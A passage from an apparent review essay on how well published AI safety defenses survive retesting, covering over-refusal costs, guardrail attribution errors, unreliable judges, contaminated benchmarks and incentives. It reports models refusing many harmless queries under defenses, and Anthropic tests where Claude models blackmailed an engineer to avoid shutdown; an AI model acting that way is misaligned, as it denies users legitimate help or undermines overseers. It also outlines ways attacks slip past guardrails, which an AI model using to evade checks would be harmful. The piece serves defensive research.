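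In the developers' own tests, the claim mostly holds for math, coding and general knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.8% on five tests of these abilities, down from 65.5%, while its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. However, its score on one of the coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A model with 14 billion parameters gained half a point overall.

Sun and colleagues also tested over-refusal. The untreated model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks. After SAVeR² it refused 22.3%, even though the training included harmless prompts to discourage this. Those prompts came from FalseReject, which was also one of the three benchmarks, and the model still refused 39% of its test prompts, up from 8%. The paper defines the safety tax as a loss of reasoning, so its claim is consistent with these figures, but refusing harmless questions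 also makes the model less useful.

### Outside tests of the remedies

No outside team appears to have retested DGR or SAVeR². *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (October 2026) compares six remedies on reasoning and over-refusal, but not these two.

STAR-1, a small, carefully filtered dataset from 2025, has been retested more often. Xie and colleagues found that training on it lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning accuracy by 17 points, while Sun and colleagues, using different tests and a different model of about the same size, found a drop of four points. Both teams were promoting rival methods. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues had less of a stake in the result, because their paper, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), was mainly about a new kind of attack. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous,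 such as how to kill a computer process. The rate rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath, which, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), trains the model to begin with a short safety statement. Sun and colleagues measured 30% for STAR-1 on the same benchmark, so the large increase is probably real.

Newer papers more often report this cost. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that its method still causes some over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that one model trained with its method complied with 81% of harmless prompts, about the same as with an older method. The model's chain of thought was unsafe 7.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% with the older method.

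Over-refusal may have gone unmeasured for so long partly because the standard testing tools did not cover it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a testing toolkit, compares four earlier ones, including HarmBench, and finds that none measured over-refusal. The paper also reports that fixing tokenization errors in existing tools raised an attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, so a bug in an attack can make a defense look stronger than it is.

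### Eleven defenses and three kinds of cost

The broadest study of these costs is *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), which tested 11 jailbreak defenses on six small models from 2024 and measured task accuracy, over-refusal and extra tokens together. The defenses operate outside the model, by filtering or rewriting text or by adding instructions. These are some of the results for Qwen2-7B. The second column shows how often the model answered unsafe questions, and the third how often it completely refused ordinary queries from real users.

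| Defense | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary queries refused | Math word problems | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1.6% | 80% | 49% |
| Self-Exam (the model checks its own answer) | 14.0% | 3.2% | 80% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard (a second model checks the answer) | 14.0% | 3.2% | 80% | 15% |
| SmoothLLM (runs several altered copies of the prompt) | 11.0% | 3.5% | 72% | 48% |
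| PriorityGoal (tells the model to put safety first) | 18.6% | 1.2% | 2% | 7% |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request first) | 0.5% | 36.6% | 50% | 11% |

No single measure would have revealed every problem with these defenses. LlamaGuard seems to reduce utility very little except on health questions, perhaps because it mistakes medical topics for dangerous ones. PriorityGoal refused slightly fewer ordinary queries than the undefended model, but its accuracy on math problems fell sharply. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy only moderately, but on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, it increased response time and energy use by more than 400%.

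The safety column is much less informative than the others. It comes from the unsafe half of XSTest, which consists of direct requests for harmful things, and the undefended model already refused most of them. Zhang and colleagues did not run jailbreaks, which these defenses are meant to stop. SmoothLLM, for example, tries to disrupt the strings of characters that automated attacks add to a prompt, and this test contains no such strings. The study is good evidence of how much the defenses reduce utility in small models, but it can't show whether the protection justifies that loss.

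### Who produced the refusal

A guardrail is a separate filter that can block a request before the model sees it. When someone tests a guardrail and a model together, either one can refuse, and published results usually give only the total number of refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a tester can separate the two by counting how often the guardrail's fixed blocking message appears and attributing the remaining refusals to the model.

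They applied this to WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two models that accept text and images. The harmful requests and the scoring stayed the same. The counts are per 100 requests.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
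| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the first two situations. The third occurs only in a test, when the tester gives the guardrail the benchmark's original request instead of the disguised version. A guardrail in real use never receives the original request, because the attacker sends only the disguised version.

Testing a guardrail on the plain request, rather than on what the attacker sent, makes it look several times as effective as it is. WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points on the plain request but by only 9 to 20 on the attacker's version. For ECSO, a defense that describes an attached image in words and then answers again, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to 3, which could be due to chance. SemanticSmooth, which rephrases the prompt several times and takes a vote, was unaffected because it doesn't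 depend on recognizing the hidden request. It cut one attack's success from 57% to 2% either way.

It isn't clear how common the error is. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other testing tools and a benchmark and found that some of it makes the error easy to commit, but the only inflated result they document is their own. Crediting a guardrail with the model's refusals is easier to avoid. The share of gain retained, for example, subtracts the undefended model's score, which removes the model's own refusals as long as the undefended model was tested under the same attack.

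### When the judge is wrong

Most of these studies use a judge model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Earlier papers found that such judges agree well with people, but mostly tested them on ordinary answers. Attacks often produce strange text, and in March 2026 *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on answers produced by attacks. Its contact author, Leo Schwinn, had also co-written the first retest of circuit breakers. The team ran five kinds of attack on four models and had people label 6,642 of the answers. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Combining their verdicts didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

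These were hard cases, however, because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved labor but left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy over all answers would be much higher. But an attack success rate is calculated from the flagged answers, so errors among them matter most. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%, though the text gives 22% as the harmless share.

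A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. If an attack makes 1,000 attempts and any flagged answer counts as a success, it has a 63% chance of a false success. At 10,000 attempts, a false success is almost certain. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts, looked like the strongest attack on one model but was the weakest after correction for false alarms.

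Judge errors can therefore make a defense look weaker than it is, whereas most of the other problems in this section make it look stronger. The risk is greatest for defenses such as circuit breakers, whose nonsensical output a judge may still flag, as the widely differing verdicts in the retest by Simko and colleagues suggest. The best remedy is for people to read a sample of the flagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting the attack as successful.

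### Tests that a defense may have seen

A public benchmark becomes less useful if developers train on it, even by accident. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

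The two sets are not directly comparable. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that allows nearly everything would score worse on the new set without being any worse at spotting harm. Young gives enough figures to separate the two effects approximately:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
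|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard's entire 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts, because it caught about one harmful prompt in five in both sets. Qwen3Guard, however, did perform much worse on the new prompts.

Training on the public prompts could explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but Young says the data can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the new prompts differ in kind, since many present a request as ordinary business or research. One of the paper's examples asks what security measures protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information. Letting such a question through may be sensible.

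Anthropic has a clearer example because it deliberately trained on cases similar to its test. The test put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The model's rate of bad behavior fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with more of these examples.

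Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not lower the rate of bad behavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on a different dataset, in which Claude advises users who face dilemmas of their own, matched the best result on the original test, about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on the audits.

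### One defense measured seven ways

The choice of utility test alone can decide whether a defense seems to have any cost. The July 2026 study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues includes a defense called PPL, which refuses any prompt that a language model finds too improbable. Its purpose is to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks add to a request. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Utility test | Without PPL | With PPL | Apparent cost |
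|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems, accuracy | 81% | 81% | None |
| MMLU-Pro health, accuracy | 53% | 53% | None |
| MMLU-Pro law, accuracy | 31% | 31% | None |
| MMLU-Pro math, accuracy | 48% | 48% | None |
| Following exact instructions, accuracy | 75% | 74% | About 1 point |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest), refused | 4.8% | 18.0% | 13 points |
| Ordinary user queries, refused | 1.6% | 42.9% | 41 points |

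PPL caused no measurable loss in the first four rows, but the last row shows that it would make a chatbot unusable. A paper that reported only the first four rows could truthfully claim no measurable loss. The results probably differ because exam questions are tidy, predictable prose, while the messages people type are often short, oddly worded or full of mistakes, which makes them look improbable.

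PPL barely improved safety in this study, reducing the share of unsafe questions answered from 7.5% to 7.0%. This is unsurprising, since those questions were in plain English and PPL detects gibberish. The paper recommends simple rules such as PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little computation. That advice is hard to reconcile with its finding that PPL refused about two in five ordinary queries.

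## How often the claims survived

Retests have mostly found smaller safety gains than the original papers reported, but the size of the shortfall varies greatly between fields and attacks. The table sorts the main retests by the cut-offs from the first section, where a gain "held" if at least 80% of it remained and was "lost" if less than 20% did. It covers only the safety part of each claim, and "not given" marks cells that can't be filled from the published figures.

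| Field | Retest | Results | Held | Reduced | Lost | Inside the claimed threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Detectors, 2017 | 10 | 0 | Not given | At least 5 | Yes for at least 6 |
| Image classifiers | ICLR defenses, 2018 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Image classifiers | Defenses built on different ideas (one for speech), 2020 | 13 | 0 | Not given | Most | Yes |
| Image classifiers | AutoAttack, models without random components, 2020 | 46 | 34 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
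| Image classifiers | AutoAttack, models with random components, 2020 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Image classifiers | Test-time defenses, 2022 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | Yes, where the paper stated one |
| Image classifiers | "Ensemble everything everywhere" on two datasets, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Image watermarks | Attacks tuned on a practice key, 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Not given |
| Image watermarks | A second watermark on top, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Not given |
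| Text watermarks | Paraphrasing, 2024 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Not given |
| Unlearning | Prompt attacks, 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Unlearning | Tampering with the model, 2025 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | For some methods only |
| Safeguards for downloadable models | Abliteration, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Disputed |
| Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses | Attacks fitted to each defense, 2025 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 | Mostly |
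| Prompt-injection defenses | Attacks on a Vicuna agent, 2025 | 8 | Not given | Not given | At least 1 | Not given |

Some rows use the retesters' verdicts because the papers don't give figures for every defense. In the 2018 row, "lost" means that Athalye and colleagues broke the defense completely, and "reduced" means that they broke it partly. For the thirteen defenses from 2020, Tramèr and colleagues say only that most added no robustness at all. The row for the twelve language model defenses is based on the assumption that attacks rarely succeeded in the original tests, which Nasr and colleagues report for most of them.

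Adding up the columns would give a meaningless total, because some methods appear in two rows and the rows count different kinds of failure, such as missed watermarks and successful jailbreaks. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues and the k-Winners-Take-All defense each appear twice. So do eight unlearning methods, of which seven held against prompts but only one, TAR, held against tampering. A method can also be recorded as "held" when nobody would use it, as with TAR, because the model could hardly write afterwards.

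### How the cut-off changes the answer

The AutoAttack results of Croce and Hein can support almost any answer, depending on the rule for counting a claim as having survived:

| Rule | Models that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reported robust accuracy | 1 of 49 | 2% |
| Loses no more than 10 points | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Loses no more than 30 points | 41 of 49 | 84% |
| Keeps at least 95% of the reported figure | 13 of 46 | 28% |
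| Keeps at least 80% | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Keeps at least 50% | 40 of 46 | 87% |

The last three rows use the 46 models in the main comparison, which lists each model's reported and retested accuracy. Two of the other three models lost more than 30 points, so 34 or 35 of all 49 would pass the 80% rule.

Requiring an exact match is too strict, since almost any improvement in the search lowers the figure a little. Rules based on percentage points lost favor models with low reported robustness. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 15.5% to 0.3%, but it passes the 30-point rule because it had only 15.5 points to lose. Another model, for CIFAR-100, fell from 28.1% to 19.0% and passes the 10-point rule despite losing about a third of its reported robustness.

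The choice of baseline can matter as much as the cut-off. If the baseline were an ordinary undefended classifier, five of the nine test-time defenses would count as held instead of none, because the underlying models were already robust.

The AutoAttack rows use this more lenient baseline. Many of the models in those rows refine adversarial training, so a stricter test is whether they outperform it. Of the other 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual budget of 8/255, 16 had reported higher robust accuracy than the plain adversarially trained model, but only nine of those were still ahead under AutoAttack.

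### Which defenses get retested

Researchers who retest defenses may choose famous ones or ones they already suspect are weak, which would make the failure rate misleading for the field as a whole. Some early retests limited this problem by choosing defenses in a way that left little room for suspicion of particular methods. Athalye and colleagues tested every ICLR 2018 defense that fit their criteria, and Carlini and Wagner tested detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

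Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defense when two relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, but AutoAttack's 46 models come from 30 papers and include many versions of adversarial training. One paper supplied four models, all of which held. Every listed model held in 20 of the 30 papers (67%), compared with 74% of models counted individually. The nine results for models with random components come from three papers, and six of those results come from testing three versions of one model at two budgets each.

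This difference in selection probably explains much of the gap between 0 of 13 and 34 of 46. Someone choosing a published model might prefer the AutoAttack count, since they could use any of the variants of a sound method. The 2020 retest is a better guide to whether a new idea is likely to work.

Unpublished results are harder to correct for. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents that use tools, mentions an automated attack that barely improved on the original ones. Its developers left out the figures because the attack added so little pressure, and they warned that the failure applied only to the attack and model they had tried. An outside team whose attack fails may not report the attempt at all, which leaves evidence in the defense's favor unpublished.

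Some successful attacks probably go unpublished too. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. It is hard to tell whether more failed attacks or more successful ones go unpublished.

### How many defenses can still be tested

*AutoAdvExBench* is a benchmark of how well AI agents can break defenses for image classifiers. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints, about 612,000 papers, and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that seemed to propose such defenses. From these they selected 211 that definitely proposed one, had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defenses from only 46 papers, or 22%.

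Most of the failures had ordinary causes, such as outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that these failures don't mean the papers were wrong. But an outsider can't easily check a result whose code no longer runs, even if the researchers shared everything that seemed necessary at the time.

Most defenses almost certainly belong in the "untested" category, even allowing for those that other teams have retested individually. The five mass retests of image classifiers in the table covered at most 73 papers, and probably fewer because some papers appear in more than one. Even if half of the 1,652 candidates were false alarms, 73 would be less than a tenth of the rest.

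### What automated retesting would change

*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, which the agent must alter within a set limit. The agent breaks the defense if the classifier's accuracy drops below half its ordinary value. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the defenses in their original code. In the conference version, published that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%. Those agents together also broke 87% of defenses that experts had rewritten as tidy teaching exercises. These rates are more than a year old, and today's much stronger models would probably do considerably better.

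In the earlier results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 31 of 51 implementations into a form it could attack, got a gradient from 22, and completed a working multi-step attack on 11. The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A defense could therefore survive an automated test just because its software is old.

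The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so trying them on all 211 would have cost less than $800 even at the higher price. If every defense were tested, nobody would need to choose among them, and the results would include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Authors could also run the agents on their own defenses before submitting a paper.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defense should have to withstand this kind of automated research. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses. That is still true of a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack, but agents that read the code and write a new attack for each defense have already automated part of the work.

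*AutoDojo* (2026) is an example of such retesting for prompt injection. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, five defenses stopped most fixed attacks. The table gives results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defense and no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks.

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Automated attacks that succeeded |
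|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 5.0% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Protect AI | 1.7% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 2.9% | 5.9% |

A fourth defense, Progent, resisted the automated attack fairly well but left the agent completing less than 7% of its tasks. Only ROPE resisted the attack without a large loss of utility. Some of the low attack success rates may be due to agents doing very little, since an agent that can't finish the user's task may also fail to finish the attacker's.

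Less intensive attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The automated attack succeeded against PIGuard 13 to 15% of the time, compared with 71% for the more intensive search by Nasr and colleagues. The benchmarks and models differed, so the gap doesn't directly measure attack strength, but it is large enough that the lower figure is a poor guide to safety. If every author had to pass the same agent's test, some would also tune their defenses to that agent. Automated retesting is therefore likely to be good at finding weak claims but much less reliable for confirming strong ones.

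Utility should also be retested under attack. In the *APEX* experiments, a competing defense, StackOne, blocked more of the agent's tool use when the attackers adapted. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. A test without attacks would not have shown this drop in utility.

### Why weak tests persist

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that attack and defense papers face very different burdens of proof. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model, while readers expect a defense to work against every attack and on many models without reducing utility. Researchers who find a strong attack on their own defense can usually no longer present it as successful, so they have a reason to stop testing while the results still look good.

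Eykholt and colleagues describe a further incentive, which is to make defenses complicated. A defense paper has to convince reviewers that the method will withstand future attacks, or at least be too complicated for them to find a flaw during the review. But complexity is not evidence that a defense is strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that many complicated defenses depended on only one or two components, and that attacks on those components could be simpler than the ones the original authors had tried.

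Tramèr and colleagues blame weak tests partly on earlier attack papers, which usually presented the final attack without explaining how the researchers had found it. Readers then copied an attack that had defeated some other defense and called their test adaptive. This lack of explanation is presumably easier to fix than a bad incentive, and Tramèr and colleagues try to fix it by describing each of their own attacks from first reading to final result.

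Testing a language model properly also takes a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, standard GCG takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find one string of about 20 tokens. A small team might therefore reuse a list of old jailbreaks instead. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that poor testing had already slowed progress on simple image problems, and that language models make the problems less clearly defined and harder to solve.

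Zhang's counts only partly support the claim, sometimes made by researchers, that the field produces about twice as many attack papers as defense papers. In 15 surveys that covered both kinds, the average was 2.15 attack papers per defense paper, with a range of 0.3 to 5.1. Across 16 larger reviews, which cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defense papers, the ratio was only 1.24. Security venues had published 2.1 attack papers per defense paper, and AI venues 1.12. The ratio also varied greatly with a review's topic. A review of certified robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, while one on attacks against models with hidden internals cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers.

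Even an accurate two-to-one ratio wouldn't mean that two teams were checking each defense. Many attack papers show that an undefended system is vulnerable, which is useful but doesn't test a claim about a defense. The field can therefore produce more than enough attacks and still have too few retests.

The best data on testing habits come from a neighboring field, backdoor defense. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a particular pattern, such as a small patch in a picture. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. About 80% released code, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. This count contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that such tests almost never happen. However, a paper may count as considering an adaptive attacker even if it made only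 one weak attempt at such an attack.

Abad and colleagues found that reporting on the safety tax was worse. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean inputs, the basic measure of how much a defense reduces performance. Over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small and fairly easy, while only about 20% used ImageNet. None of the five most commonly used attacks was newer than 2021.

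Testing a defense only on MNIST can hide large failures. When Abad and colleagues retested 16 backdoor defenses, several did well on MNIST, including one that kept accuracy near 99% while attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. On ImageNet, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the classifier useful. The other defenses either let the attacks through or destroyed most of the model's accuracy.

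### The case for imperfect defenses

A stricter standard could also do harm. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers already expect defenses to be almost perfect and reject many on suspicion alone, while accepting attacks that rely on generous assumptions. In the hospital attack described earlier, the requests meant to hide the attacker's tracks succeeded every time when the attacker knew the whole access log, but only 25% of the time when the attacker knew part of it. Zhang makes a similar complaint and adds that companies have little reason to publish the defenses they use, so defenders may be more successful than the literature suggests.

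Eykholt and colleagues also think this standard has narrowed the range of defenses. All 31 defenses they looked at in an open-source IBM toolbox either filtered the input or changed the model. None relied on the rest of the system, even though simple monitoring for suspicious queries could stop some existing attacks before they began. Such monitoring can't count in a defense's favor when the test gives the attacker a private copy of the model.

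As with the image classifiers, this complaint does little to excuse most of the failed claims in the table, because many of those papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Mądry and colleagues claimed only a partial defense, and their result was the most durable of the period.

The critics have a stronger point when they object to "broken" as a final verdict. TAR kept about 74% of its gain against abliteration on one set of harmful requests, and MELON made individual injection attempts by human attackers much less likely to work. Both results would matter to someone who wants to slow attackers down. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it within a day. That standard is right for downloadable models, but a company that can close an attacker's account might reasonably value the delay. Reporting the attacker's budget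 and the share of the gain that remains would let readers judge for themselves.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is for conferences to create a track for papers that refute earlier ones, because breaking a single defense rarely earns a publication. But the track could make the selection bias worse if it accepted only successful refutations. A better version would accept a retest based on its plan, before anyone knew the result, and publish it either way. The original authors should also have a chance to reply, since retests can contain errors. A defender found one in the first version of the retest of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

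Releasing trained models is probably the most useful step for the least money. Outside teams tested circuit breakers within weeks because the models were public, while the larger versions of "Ensemble everything everywhere" remain untested because their models were not released. Carlini and colleagues couldn't run the code from 165 papers, so releasing code alone is not enough. Authors would also need to release the trained weights and a saved software environment, so that retesters could start with the attack instead of spending a week on repairs. For models with dangerous abilities, controlled access for outside testers would be safer than a public download, but it would limit who could check the claim.

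Paid outside testing suits commercial systems better than academic prototypes. It can pay for more effort than most research groups could afford. But even a very large program can miss a serious weakness. Anthropic's program found no universal jailbreak in a system that outside experts later broke. The company being tested also usually chooses the target, the rules and which results to publish. Such a program would be a more convincing check on the company's claims if the testers could publish their failures and successes without its approval.

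None of these changes would make authors measure utility properly. Reviewers could do that by requiring every defense paper to report ordinary accuracy or helpfulness, over-refusal where it applies, and running time, all on the same version of the system that faced the attacks. Without the same-version requirement, a paper can report safety from a strict setting and utility from a lenient one. Most of these measurements take much less work than a strong attack, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.
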